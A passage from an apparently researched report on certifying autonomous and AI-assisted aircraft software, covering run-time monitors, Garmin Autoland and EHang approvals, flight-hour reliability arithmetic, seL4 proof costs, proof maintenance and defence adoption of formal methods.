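Run-time assurance could also strengthen the ACAS X result. Jeannin and colleagues suggested checking each advisory against the safe regions in flight and replacing it if it fails. Because the regions apply at every point, this check would cover the interpolation that their comparison of the table had to leave out. It wouldn't help in the more than 10 billion sample situations where no available advisory meets the conditions, because the monitor would have no safe advisory to switch to. Monitors can also conflict. With an intruder above and the ground below, a collision monitor might command a descent that the altitude monitor would block, so engineers have to prove that the two work together.

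### Which flight functions are within reach

| Method | What it guarantees | What people must still establish |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about motion | No collision in any encounter that fits the model, if the advice stays within the safe regions | Real aircraft and pilots fit the model, and the real system gives that advice |
| Proof about a network | The output has a stated property for every input in a stated range | The property is the right one, and the inputs describe the world correctly |
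| Run-time assurance | The aircraft stays within a limit, whatever the complex function does | The sensors, the switching time and the fallback are good enough |

Engineers can already prove the correctness of functions that have a geometric goal and take only a few physical measurements as input, such as geo-fences, altitude floors and collision avoidance against aircraft that report their positions. They can do the same for a small neural network that replaces a lookup table, if its specification comes from a proof about motion. A monitor like the fence checker can keep a planner's routes out of forbidden areas, but it doesn't ensure that the routes are good. A route that circles until fuel runs low would satisfy both the geo-fence and the altitude floor, so fuel needs its own limit.

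Proving that a perception system is safe is feasible only where another instrument can check its output. If a camera system reports the position of a runway, a monitor can compare this with satellite navigation and a surveyed map, and reject the report if they differ by more than a set distance. No such check exists for a glider without a radio, a flock of birds or a vehicle that has strayed onto the runway. If the camera is the only sensor that could detect the hazard, the monitor cannot detect that the camera missed it.

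Choosing a place to land after an engine failure is harder still. The camera may be the only sensor that can distinguish a flat field from one full of people. The aircraft also has to descend through any altitude floor, so the monitor must relax its limit just as the decision becomes critical. Without power, the aircraft may be unable to climb away, which may leave the monitor without a safe fallback.

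## How autonomous aircraft are approved

The FAA and EASA have already approved a system that decides where to land when nobody on board can fly the aircraft. If the pilot of a light aircraft collapses, Garmin's Emergency Autoland takes over, picks an airport, lands there and stops the engine. It uses only airports with a published satellite-navigation approach, so it doesn't have to tell an empty field from a crowded one. Franklin explains in *Emergency Autoland* (2021), an article for EASA, that the system looks for airports within 200 nautical miles and weighs runway size, distance, fuel, terrain and weather.

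Few autonomous aircraft or functions have got as far. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Aircraft or system | Civil approval | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Garmin Emergency Autoland | FAA and EASA approval on several light aircraft | Emergencies only |
| EHang EH216-S, a pilotless passenger aircraft | Chinese type, production, airworthiness and operating certificates | No public ticket sales yet |
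| US delivery drones | Seven operators with air carrier certificates | Conditions set for each operator |
| Skyways V2, a cargo drone | FAA permission to fly beyond the pilot's sight | One route, to an offshore platform |
| Cessna Caravans flown by Reliable Robotics and Joby | Test and demonstration flights | Safety pilot aboard |

Published accounts of these approvals describe flight tests, operating limits and people who can step in, and none mentions a formal proof. Some manufacturers may have used one without saying so, but a company that wants to rely on proof can't cite any of these aircraft as a precedent.

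### Why a few hundred landings can support Autoland

Garmin had flown 800 test flights in the Piper M600 by spring 2019 (Twin & Turbine, 2019), and AIN (2020) reported the FAA's approval for that aircraft. Daher, which makes the TBM 940, reported 200 automatic landings for that model (AOPA, *HomeSafe certified for TBM 940*).

If a system fails in a fraction p of landings, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1 in 100, that chance drops below 5% at 299 landings, so 299 successes in a row give 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 100 landings. Daher's 200 landings, if all of them succeeded, would give the same confidence that Autoland fails less than about once in 67 landings. Autoland may be far more reliable than that, but 200 landings alone are too few to show it.

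No airline could accept such a limit for everyday landings. Phil Straub of Garmin told The Air Current, an aviation news service, that Autoland is for a "post-catastrophic" event, since a flight that loses its crew will probably crash without it. This reasoning allowed Garmin to certify Autoland to a lower reliability standard than the automatic landing systems on airliners.

Suppose pilots collapse once in a million flight hours and Autoland fails once in 100 attempts. Crashes from this cause would fall from one in a million flight hours to one in 100 million. Engineers could support the new figure with 299 landings and medical statistics, whereas demonstrating it directly would take 300 million flight hours.

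The same reasoning doesn't cover a mistaken activation, which could happen in any hour of any flight. Safety then depends on a healthy pilot who can switch Autoland off, so an aircraft with nobody aboard would need other evidence.

The first emergency use, in December 2025, didn't match the assumption behind the approval either. After a King Air B200 lost cabin pressure, Autoland activated automatically and landed it safely. FLYING Magazine's *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that both pilots were conscious but chose to monitor the system because conditions were complex. Pilots who can still fly should compare Autoland with their own chance of landing safely, which is much better than an unconscious pilot's. Franklin's article warns against using it when the pilot is fully capable of landing.

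Straub told Twin & Turbine that certification involved three branches of the FAA, because Autoland also affects air traffic control and the people in the cockpit. The FAA still judges each installation separately. The FAA's *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026) warns that parts of an emergency autoland system may not be able to meet rules that assume a pilot is flying. The applicant must then identify compensating features and ask the FAA to accept them as equally safe.

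A proof could support part of that case, for instance by showing that the software never selects a runway shorter than the aircraft needs. Proving that it selects the best airport would first require a definition of "best", including how many extra miles the aircraft should fly to reach clearer weather.

### How many flight hours could replace a proof

Many failures can occur at any moment, so engineers count flight hours instead of landings. As with the record of airliner software, to show with 95% confidence that the hourly failure rate is below a given limit, aircraft must fly about 3 divided by that limit in hours without a failure. The table applies this to a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 1,000 hours a year.

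| Failure rate to demonstrate | Hours without a failure | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 11 days |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 3 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 300 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 30,000 years |

A single failure during the test raises the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7, so the last row becomes 4.7 billion hours. If the engineers fix the fault by changing the software, they may also have to restart the count of test hours.

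Publicized demonstration flights are very short on this scale. *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Joby's automated Cessna Caravan flew 3,199 miles across the United States without control inputs from its safety pilot. At an assumed average of 160 miles per hour, that is 20 hours of flight. If nothing went wrong, those hours show with 95% confidence only that the system fails less than once in about seven hours on average.

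Engineers can reach more demanding targets by combining parts. Suppose an aircraft can fly on either of two computers, each of which fails about once in 32,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Checking each computer's failure rate takes about 95,000 hours of testing, which is feasible.

Duplicating the computers protects against worn-out components but not against a fault in software that both share, because an input that makes one fail will make the other fail at the same moment. Proof is most useful against these faults, since neither duplication nor any affordable number of flight hours can rule them out. Writing two different programs helps, though programmers working separately can still misread the same requirement in the same way.

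### EHang's certificates in China

China has gone furthest in approving pilotless passenger aircraft. EHang's EH216-S already had type, airworthiness and production certificates when Hey Airlines, the company's joint venture in Hefei, received an operating certificate for pilotless passenger flights in 2025. *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (Yan, 2026) reports more than 5,000 such flights in Hefei.

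EHang still can't sell tickets to the public. The final approval is late, according to *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* (Wu, 2026), a Chinese business newspaper's report on the company's results. EHang's chief executive blamed the regulator's general caution after a serious accident in June involving a light aircraft with a pilot aboard. Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* calls the delay an "indefinite regulatory stall". A complete set of certificates has therefore not been enough to start a commercial service, and better evidence about EHang's software might not remove the obstacle the company describes.

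EHang claims nearly 100,000 safe flights for the whole EH216 series, a total that excludes any unsafe ones. If the average flight lasted ten minutes and no flight had a serious failure, that would be about 17,000 hours, enough to support a failure rate below about one in 5,600 hours. The 5,000 passenger flights alone would support a rate below about one in 280 hours. If China's regulator applied a target anywhere near one failure in a billion hours, it must have relied mainly on other evidence, such as redundancy and tests of individual parts.

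### Limiting where a drone may fly

For small drones, regulators can limit the harm a crash would do instead of requiring crashes to be extremely rare. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* counts seven drone operators certificated under Part 135, the rules for small air carriers. These certificates cover the operator's organisation, crew and procedures, but don't approve the design of the drones.

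The FAA has also approved drone designs. In 2022 it issued a type certificate for Matternet's M2, the first for a delivery drone, using criteria based on durability and reliability. Matternet had to fly the drone throughout its permitted conditions without losing control of it or letting it leave its operating area. Matternet also had to verify safety-related software by testing, so it had little reason to offer a formal proof.

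Suppose a drone crashes once in 10,000 hours and endangers 10 square metres of ground when it does. If there are 100 people outdoors per square kilometre, the chance that someone is in that area is about 1 in 1,000, so the drone would hit someone about once in 10 million hours. The operator needs only about 30,000 hours of failure-free flying to support the crash rate, because the remaining factor of 1,000 comes from the low population density. Over a city with 5,000 people outdoors per square kilometre, the same drone would hit someone about once in 200,000 hours.

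*FAA Clears Skyways Drone for BVLOS Flight to Shell Gulf Platform* (Comoglio, 2026) describes an approval of this kind, which lets Skyways fly its V2 drone beyond the pilot's sight from a Shell site in Louisiana to a platform in the Gulf. The approval provides little evidence about whether the same software would be safe over a city such as Houston.

The calculation also assumes that the drone stays over the thinly populated area, so a fault that carries it into a town invalidates the figure for people on the ground. A geo-fence can keep the drone inside the area, and engineers can prove the fence correct. An operator could therefore use flight hours as evidence for the drone as a whole and a proof as evidence for the fence. The fence would need its own position sensor and some way to end the flight, or a single fault could disable both the drone and the fence.

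### Part 108 and declarations of compliance

The FAA has proposed a general rule, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that qualified operators would no longer need case-by-case waivers. Manufacturers would declare that a design meets standards the FAA has accepted, instead of obtaining a type certificate.

The FAA published its proposed rule in August 2025, but the rule isn't final. An executive order had set a deadline of 2 April 2026 (DLA Piper, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework*, 2025). The FAA didn't send the final version for White House review until 10 July (Harrison, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, 2026). It was still under review on 3 December, four days before a separate deadline set by Congress (Ryan, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026).

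A declaration removes one obstacle to formal proof, because the manufacturer doesn't have to persuade an official in advance that its method is sound. But the manufacturer may also have less reason to use proof. If it can meet the accepted standard by flying a set number of test hours, a proof wouldn't help it get approval. Much will depend on what the standards require for software.

The proposal's most disputed provision would require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to Part 108 drones in some circumstances. In those circumstances, engineers would mainly have to prove that a drone avoids aircraft that do broadcast their position, which they can already do. Without the provision, the drone also has to detect the aircraft that don't, using a camera or radar.

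The new rule wouldn't make the silent aircraft easier to see, however, and its pilot would have to spot a small drone in time, which is difficult. Ryan lists exceptions for aircraft that are using airports, in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas, so drones flying there would still need to detect silent traffic. The FAA reopened comments on these provisions in January 2026. A later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

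### Cargo aircraft and remote pilots

Makers of larger autonomous aircraft are keeping a pilot aboard for now. Reliable Robotics has fitted a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine aircraft often used for cargo, with a system that taxis, takes off and lands. *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the aircraft began flying from Albuquerque's main airport in October under a three-year programme that collects data for future certification standards. The programme may also allow some commercial services before certification.

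Reliable Robotics flew an aircraft on 21 October with a safety pilot aboard and a second pilot supervising from California, more than 700 miles away. *Reliable Robotics hits a $1B valuation* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) puts the company's first FAA approval 18 to 24 months away, and that approval would still require a pilot in the cockpit. The chief executive expects flights without a pilot on board to be at least three years away.

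Having a remote pilot can reduce the evidence needed about the software, but only for faults that leave the pilot enough time to act. An aircraft 200 feet above the runway and descending at 12 feet per second will touch down in about 17 seconds. If the remote pilot takes eight seconds to respond, as the two crews of the Lion Air 737 MAX did, and the radio link adds another second, more than half of that time is gone.

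The link can also fail. Suppose it is down for one hour in 1,000, and the software needs the remote pilot to handle a fault once in 100,000 hours. If the two are unrelated, they will coincide about once in 100 million hours. But a power failure on the aircraft might cause both, and an attacker might jam the link. The software that flies the aircraft after the link is lost therefore needs strong evidence that it works correctly, however good the remote pilot is.

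### Rules for learned components

None of these routes includes a method for manufacturers to certify a neural network. Three sets of documents are meant to provide one, but none yet includes a settled way for applicants to earn certification credit for a proof about a neural network.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, set up a joint committee on machine learning in 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) describes what a standard would need to cover. The standard, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

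The standard has to cover functions that developers can't easily write down as requirements. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives the examples of perception in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path. Cofer helped to develop DO-333 and now sits on the SAE committee, according to the programme of CAV's 2026 research workshop, *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)*, so the committee has a member with direct experience of how proofs came to count for ordinary software. Developers can't claim credit under the standard until the committee finishes it and regulators recognise it.

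EASA has moved further towards binding rules. Its proposal NPA 2025-07 sets out specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* calls it the first step in the rulemaking. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* says the requirements don't depend on a particular technology and cover transparency, human oversight and safety throughout the system's life.

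Meanwhile, EASA applies its earlier concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular design. The papers cover AI that assists people such as pilots and air traffic controllers. They set objectives and leave developers to find suitable tools and methods. An applicant could submit a proof that a network's output is stable, but would have to justify the method, much as Airbus did before DO-333. EASA's joint study with Collins explored such proofs but did not make them an accepted means of compliance.

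The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan for developing policy, so it doesn't offer credit for proofs or any other evidence. It favours introducing AI gradually, starting where the risk is low, and treats systems that stop learning before flight separately from those that continue. This distinction matters because a proof that a network never commands more than, say, 2 degrees of elevator movement no longer applies if the network's weights change in flight. Engineers would have to prove this for every network that the learning could produce, or limit the output with run-time assurance. In its list of small-aeroplane issues, the FAA describes policy on adaptive autopilots, which adjust themselves in flight, as still in draft.

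Any of these frameworks will also need evidence that proof can't supply, particularly about the data. Suppose a network must miss a runway in fewer than 1 in 10,000 images. By the same arithmetic as for flight hours, engineers need about 30,000 test images without a miss. A camera taking 30 images a second would collect these in ten 100-second approaches. But successive images are almost identical, so the effective sample size is closer to ten than to 30,000. A robustness proof can cover small variations around each image, but engineers still need to test the network on more flown approaches, at other airports and in worse weather.

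### How military approval differs

In the United States, the armed services approve the airworthiness of their own aircraft. They start from a shared handbook of criteria, MIL-HDBK-516, and adapt it to each design. A sufficiently senior official can formally accept a remaining risk if the mission justifies it. A civil manufacturer can't get a type certificate by arguing that its customers are willing to accept the risk.

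A military service can therefore field an autonomous aircraft on evidence that would not satisfy the FAA, especially if the aircraft carries no one and flies over a closed range or a battlefield. The service also has more reason to value a proof of isolation, because it expects attacks on its software. HACMS suited military use well because it focused on intruders.

Formal proof still isn't routine, despite this greater freedom. In the abstract of his 2026 talk, Cofer says defence and aerospace companies still face barriers to using formal methods, although big technology companies already use them at scale. A military approval also doesn't carry over to civil use. To sell the same aircraft to a cargo airline, a manufacturer would have to show the FAA how its evidence meets the civil rules, including where the military had accepted a risk.

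## Estimating the cost and finding who will pay

*Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014) estimates that verified critical code costs $200 to $400 a line. Three of the paper's six authors were seL4 researchers, and the other three worked for General Dynamics, which already had a related kernel in commercial products and planned to bring seL4 to market too. The range is therefore a supplier's estimate, though it is based partly on a real project.

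### What the published figures cover

That project was seL4 itself. Its correctness proof cost $362 a line and its security proofs another $78, for a total of $440, a little above the top of the range. For 8,500 lines of C, that comes to about $3.7 million. The correctness proof accounts for $3.1 million of this, or about $280,000 per person-year if the 11 person-years Heiser counts cover the same work.

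The bottom of the range is a forecast by Potts and colleagues, who estimated that a similar proof would cost about half as much the next time. The seL4 team had to learn and invent a lot during the first one. Potts and colleagues considered the lower cost comparable to that of ordinary, low-assurance software of the same kind.

| Item | Published cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, correctness | $362 a line | Proof that the code meets its specification |
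| seL4, security | $78 a line | Further proofs, such as integrity and confidentiality |
| A similar proof, repeated | About $200 a line | A forecast made in 2014 |
| Common Criteria EAL6 | $1,000 a line | A rule of thumb for design, coding and certification |
| CompCert | Six person-years | Proof of the compiler |

Taxpayers have paid for many of the tools, which an estimate of cost per line can easily omit. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC*, count more than £9.3 million and €4.98 million of public research funding connected with ESBMC, a model checker begun in 2009. Cordeiro leads its development and co-founded a company based on it. An aircraft maker can use such a tool for far less than it cost to build, but may need it to work for as long as the aircraft stays in service. Dantas and colleagues list sustaining the open-source project as an unsolved problem.

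### Is proof cheaper than conventional assurance?

Potts and colleagues compare seL4's $440 a line with the $1,000 rule of thumb for EAL6, the second-highest level of Common Criteria. But the $1,000 includes designing the system, writing it and getting it certified, while the $440 covers only the proofs. The proved kernel is cheaper only if everything else costs less than the remaining $560 a line, or $4.8 million for a kernel of seL4's size. EAL6 is also a security evaluation, so its price is a poor guide to what DO-178C costs.

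People often repeat a figure of $25 million and five years for conventional level A software, but comparing that with the cost of proof requires a program size. At 10,000 lines, $25 million is $2,500 a line, more than six times the top of the range for proof. At the 127,000 lines that the Little Bird's two computers ran, it is $197 a line, slightly below the bottom of the range.

A comparison within one company is more reliable because the same people write similar software using both methods. Airbus found unit proof cheaper than unit testing, and Dassault saved about a person-month per release. The possible savings are limited, though, because unit proof replaces only one part of verification. If verification takes 70% of development costs, as it once did at Airbus, halving all of it would cut the total by 35%.

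*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* makes the bolder claim that engineers can now build high-assurance systems on seL4 "for a cost that is lower than traditional testing". This is believable for systems like those it describes, where the architecture enforces the important properties and the kernel's proof already exists. If ten projects shared the $3.7 million, each would pay $370,000, while a project that treats the money as already spent would count none of it. A company that needs a new kernel proved would have to pay the whole amount.

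Klein and colleagues' claim can't include the cost of civil certification, because nobody sought certification for the HACMS vehicles. An aircraft maker would have to pay for that and for the kind of expert help that DARPA funded for Boeing's engineers. The claim may well be right for research vehicles and some military systems, but it doesn't show whether proof would save an airliner manufacturer money.

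### A worked estimate for the Little Bird

The simplest way to budget for a proof is to multiply the price per line by the number of lines. The table applies this method to the Little Bird's software at the size it reached during HACMS. The calculation assumes that engineers prove every line to seL4's standard, that 2014 prices still apply and that cost rises in proportion to size.

| Software | Lines | At $200 a line | At $400 a line |
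|---|---|---|---|
| A kernel like seL4 | 10,000 | $2 million | $4 million |
| Flight control computer | 40,000 | $8 million | $16 million |
| Mission computer | 87,000 | $17 million | $35 million |
| Both computers | 127,000 | $25 million | $51 million |

The last assumption conflicts with Heiser's rule that effort grows with the square of the specification's size. The Little Bird's code is about 15 times as long as seL4's. If its specification were also 15 times as long, a single proof of the whole would take 225 times as much effort as seL4's, or about 2,500 person-years. At $280,000 per person-year, that is about $700 million.

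Nobody would do it that way. Suppose instead that the helicopter uses an existing proved kernel, and that the components people must trust above it, such as the authentication and the geo-fence, total 5,000 lines. Proving those would cost $1 million to $2 million. The estimate for one helicopter ranges from $1 million to $700 million, depending almost entirely on what engineers choose to prove and how well they can divide it up.

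Some lines of code are also harder to verify than others. The seL4 team designed their kernel with the proof in mind, while Boeing's C++ was years old and had no written specification to meet. Verifying the helicopter's inner control loop requires mathematics about the aircraft, which seL4's cost doesn't include. The flight control code also grew from 20,000 lines to 40,000 during HACMS. This method would have doubled its estimated cost, even though the code was still flying the same helicopter.

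The 127,000 lines also exclude the underlying operating systems, Linux and VxWorks, so a proof of the application would have to assume that they work. Potts and colleagues expect that a million-line system with a small trusted computing base might need proofs for only a few tens of thousands of lines. At their prices, proving 30,000 lines would cost $6 million to $12 million, compared with $200 million to $400 million for the full million.

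### Repairing proofs when the software changes

Updating a proof as the software changes may cost more than producing the first one. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that almost half of all spending over the 25-year life of a large software system goes on finding and fixing bugs. Each fix changes the program, and a proof about the old program doesn't automatically apply to the new one.

The counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 2 never equals 7, because it is always even. Suppose someone changes the step to 3. The counter now runs 0, 3, 6, 9 and still never equals 7, but the old proof fails because 3 is odd. Someone has to find a new argument, in this case that the counter is always a multiple of 3. If the step had changed to 1, the proof would also have failed, this time because the counter does reach 7. Engineers can't tell from the failed proof alone whether they have broken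 the program or only the argument.

Potts and colleagues present this as an advantage, because rerunning a proof shows at once whether a change may have broken a guarantee, whereas conventional developers need expensive informal checks after every change. They are right, and it helps most when the tools can repair the proof themselves. For at least 86% of the C functions in Airbus's three newer products, the prover needed nothing from a person beyond the contract, so it may well succeed again unaided after a small change.

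seL4's proof is much more exposed to change because people wrote it by hand, and many parts rely on the same facts about the kernel. The abstracts for the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit include two examples. Rob Sison's project to prove the absence of timing leaks used to break a large number of the existing correctness proofs, until the team rethought how to verify one key aspect. Ryan Barry of Proofcraft describes extending the security proofs to 64-bit Arm. There, the contents of some processor registers can persist when the kernel switches from one program to another, so the team needed new proof techniques to show that nothing leaks.

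A simple formula gives a feel for the lifetime cost. Let C be the cost of the original proof, n the number of later releases, f the share of the proof that each release disturbs, and r the cost of repairing that share compared with writing it the first time. The total is:

C × (1 + n × f × r)

Suppose a proof costs $4 million, the software has a release every year for 20 years, and each release disturbs 5% of the proof. If repairing that 5% costs a tenth as much as the original work on it (r = 0.1), the lifetime total is $4.4 million. If it costs the same, the total is $8 million. If it costs twice as much, because the people making the repairs must first understand an argument someone else wrote years ago, the total is $12 million. A buyer who compares only the price of the first proof could easily choose a method that costs more over the software's lifetime.

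### Reopening the approval

A repaired proof doesn't restore the software's approval. A changed version needs fresh evidence, and how much depends on what changed.

| Change | Effect on the proofs | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| New camera software in its own partition | None, if its permissions stay the same | Test it at its own assurance level |
| One function rewritten to the same contract | Prove that function again | Check the compiled code and repeat affected tests |
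| A function's contract changed | Prove the function and its callers again | Review the new requirement |
| New kernel feature | Possibly repair proofs throughout the kernel | Reassess every system that uses the feature |
| New type of processor | Redo the parts that depend on hardware | Test on the new computer |

The first row gives the best economic argument for isolation. In the same summit programme, Philipp Scholl of ABB, which makes protection and control systems for energy and transport, describes a trial of seL4 for this purpose. EU law now requires timely software updates over a product's long life, and ABB wants to update less critical programs without disturbing the certified ones next to them. Scholl presents the trial as an evaluation with open problems, so it isn't yet evidence that a certifier will accept less work.

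The Orange Book, an older set of US criteria for secure computers, contains a precedent for a lighter process. Its rating maintenance phase focused on what had changed and how that affected the whole system, and Potts and colleagues recommend reviving this approach. Proofs suit it well because they record which guarantees depend on which parts of the code.

### The 737 MAX navigation fault

A fault in the Boeing 737 MAX's flight management computer, which gives the autopilot a path to follow, shows how long a change to certified software can take. In rare circumstances, when pilots abandon a landing, the autopilot switches to a simpler way of controlling pitch, which gives the pilots more to do. CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* reports that this involves a precision approach flown with the autopilot on.

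The Canadian airline WestJet encountered the fault in November 2024. Boeing informed all 737 operators 21 months later, in August 2026. Business Standard's *Boeing identifies issue with 737 Max software that may prompt delays* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Boeing originally planned a permanent fix for 2028 and was trying to bring it forward. On the original schedule, the fix would come more than three years after the first report.

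An FAA review board decided in October 2026 that the fault was not a safety risk, on the grounds that the pilots remain in control (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue*). The FAA issued a bulletin that airlines don't have to follow, and by mid-October it was preparing to certify the 737 MAX 10 with the fault still present, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Airlines may refuse delivery as FAA to certify Boeing jet*.

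Certification may explain only part of the delay. Boeing may also have spent time diagnosing the fault or waiting to combine the fix with others, and there is little reason to hurry when a fault doesn't endanger the aircraft. Model checking might have caught the fault if the requirements said that full guidance must remain available throughout an abandoned landing, but that depends on the fault's cause, which the published accounts don't explain.

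Airbus could tell airlines to replace the A320's suspect software before the next flight because the replacement was an older version that already had approval. Aviation Week's *Boeing Rolling Back 737 Software To Keep MAX Deliveries Flowing* reports that Boeing also returned to earlier software on new aircraft, because operators refused to use the latest version. But the MAX 7 and MAX 10 run only on the new software, so they have no earlier version to return to. When a manufacturer has to create a new version, proof can shorten some of the checking, but the manufacturer still has to test the software on the aircraft's computer, get it approved and install it across the fleet.

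US airlines had been stricter than the regulator for years. *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) reports that they had kept a version nearly a decade old because the newer one had so many faults. United, which has 167 firm orders for the MAX 10, said it was not accepting new aircraft with the newer software. Buyers will therefore sometimes insist on software that works better than the safety rules require. This gives manufacturers a commercial reason to find faults early, though buyers won't necessarily ask for a proof.

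### Why everyone waits for someone else

A panel at the 2026 seL4 Summit discussed why demand for proof has stayed low. Its members came from Collins Aerospace, Thales, Proofcraft, the British defence ministry's laboratory and the compliance-testing firm SafeShark. The programme describes a deadlock in which companies won't invest in maturing the technology without a market, the market won't grow until authorities require the technology, and authorities won't require it until it is mature.

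Suppliers, manufacturers and regulators each have good reason to be cautious. Suppose it costs a supplier $6 million to prepare a proved kernel for certification, and each aircraft programme would pay $1 million for it. The supplier would need six customers to break even, and each would rather not be the first to take the kernel to a regulator. If a regulator made proof compulsory at this stage, manufacturers would have to depend on a handful of suppliers and specialists.

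The benefits are also hard to show to whoever controls the budget. Bernardi and colleagues point out that when verification finds a bug, engineers fix it and no failure occurs. The company can add up what the proof cost, but it has no record of the failure it avoided.

The deadlock is only part of the explanation. Airbus adopted unit proof without a mandate because it expected to save money on tests it was already paying for. Waiting makes the most sense when proof adds a benefit that no rule or customer demands, such as protection against an intruder who has taken over the camera. Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, which sells an operating system based on seL4, argued at the same summit that the remaining obstacles are "largely self-inflicted". He blames a history of promising too much, tools that are painful to use, and researchers who stay in the laboratory instead of supporting customers. If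 he is right, a mandate would bring in customers, but many of them would struggle to use the products.

### What defence buyers can do

Defence ministries are the most plausible first customers, since they expect attacks and can pay for development. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is a security agency rather than a military buyer, began looking at seL4 in 2016 and has since invested in products based on it. The US Senate Armed Services Committee has directed the defence department to write a strategy for moving DARPA's formal methods research into production.

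*Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), a presentation by the department's principal director for advanced computing and software, outlines that strategy. The department would measure costs and benefits, fit formal methods into its normal way of developing software, and work with industry. The strategy was still awaiting decisions in May 2026. Shull counts more than 20 successful transfers of DARPA's technology to acquisition programmes.

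One barrier Shull lists is the "misconception" that formal methods cost too much and take too long. Shull may be right, but the department is still gathering evidence. A 2025 assessment found that formal methods had improved cost, quality and schedule on a real product, though Shull gives no figures. DARPA is running pilot projects, called capstones, from 2025 to 2028 to collect data over a longer period. It is also funding companies to test whether the methods make commercial sense.

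The capstones could provide the numbers missing from every estimate above, especially on maintenance. More than 80 defence programmes now follow a policy that requires them to deliver working software at least once a year, so their engineers would have to repair any proofs on that schedule. The results will be most useful if DARPA records how much help each contractor got from the tools' inventors, since that is hard to establish for HACMS.

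Besides money, officials need something definite to put in a contract. The defence companies' technology chiefs at DARPA's round tables all supported demonstrations of a "cyber resiliency block upgrade", a package of security improvements for an existing system. But Shull ended the presentation by asking industry how the government would describe the requirements for one, monitor progress and know whether it had succeeded.

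### Adopting proof in stages

Part of the answer may be what Shull calls "ratcheting levels", a scale on which a programme starts with cheap automatic analysis and moves up as far as its needs justify the rising cost. The last column of the table gives the nearest equivalent in HACMS and isn't part of Shull's proposal.

| Level | What the contractor delivers | Nearest equivalent in HACMS |
|---|---|---|
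| 1 | A description of the architecture, extracted automatically | Boeing's AADL model, though engineers wrote it by hand |
| 2 | Automated descriptions of the valid inputs at every interface | Checks on commands from the ground, which cover only one interface |
| 3 | A certificate of memory safety | Code written in Ivory, though the proof of Ivory's guarantee was unfinished |
| 4 | Models, with proofs of stated properties | The model of the Little Bird's message handling |
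| 5 | Specifications of correct behaviour, with proofs of security against defined threats | seL4 on the quadcopter, for correct behaviour only |

The scale lets an official write "level 3" into a contract and check that the certificate arrives, and it lets a contractor begin without hiring a team of proof specialists. It would also make claims about "verified" software easier to compare. The Little Bird, for example, had parts at several levels and some at none.

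Programmes risk stopping at the cheaper levels of verification, such as memory safety. A memory-safe flight control program can still command the wrong elevator movement. DO-178C sets the assurance level by how much harm a failure could do, whereas Shull's levels describe kinds of evidence. Unless someone decides which kind of evidence each degree of harm requires, contractors will tend to choose the level they can afford.

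### Credit from civil regulators

For makers of civil aircraft, certification credit matters more than any of this, because it determines whether a proof replaces an existing cost or adds a new one. Suppose the unit tests for a component cost $100,000 and a proof costs $80,000. The manufacturer saves $20,000 if the proof earns credit and replaces the tests, but otherwise pays for both, a total of $180,000.

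A recent change to a draft European cybersecurity standard addresses the same problem. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will apply in full to hardware and software products from December 2027, and products that follow an agreed standard will count as complying. June Andronick of Proofcraft found that the draft standard for operating systems didn't mention formal verification, so the makers of a proved system would still have had to produce weaker evidence, such as a scan of the source code for memory errors. The drafters accepted three additions from Andronick, covering proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality. The standard isn't final. The Act also exempts products certified under EU aviation safety law, so the change will help aircraft only indirectly, by enlarging the market for proved operating systems.

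Aviation already has DO-333 and mainly lacks finished examples of its use. A mandate would be premature while so few companies could comply. Public money would be better spent taking one modest system built on a proved kernel through civil approval and publishing the evidence, the regulator's objections and the hours worked. DARPA's earlier programmes stopped before civil approval.

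## Staffing the work and automating the proofs

Most of the cost of a proof is skilled labor, which is scarce. Verified flight software requires four skills, and one person rarely has all of them.

Writing a specification takes knowledge of the aircraft as well as logic. Whoever writes the rate limiter's contract has to know why the limit is 2 units and notice that a function whose output never changes would also respect it. Building a model takes judgement about what can go wrong, such as a stuck sensor, a slow pilot or a flipped bit. Guiding a prover means supplying facts it can't find by itself, such as that the counter is always even. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), written for users of a programming language with a built-in verifier, points out that most developers never learned the logic this takes. A regulator has to judge the evidence, which means spotting a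 false axiom or an unjustified assumption in someone else's argument.

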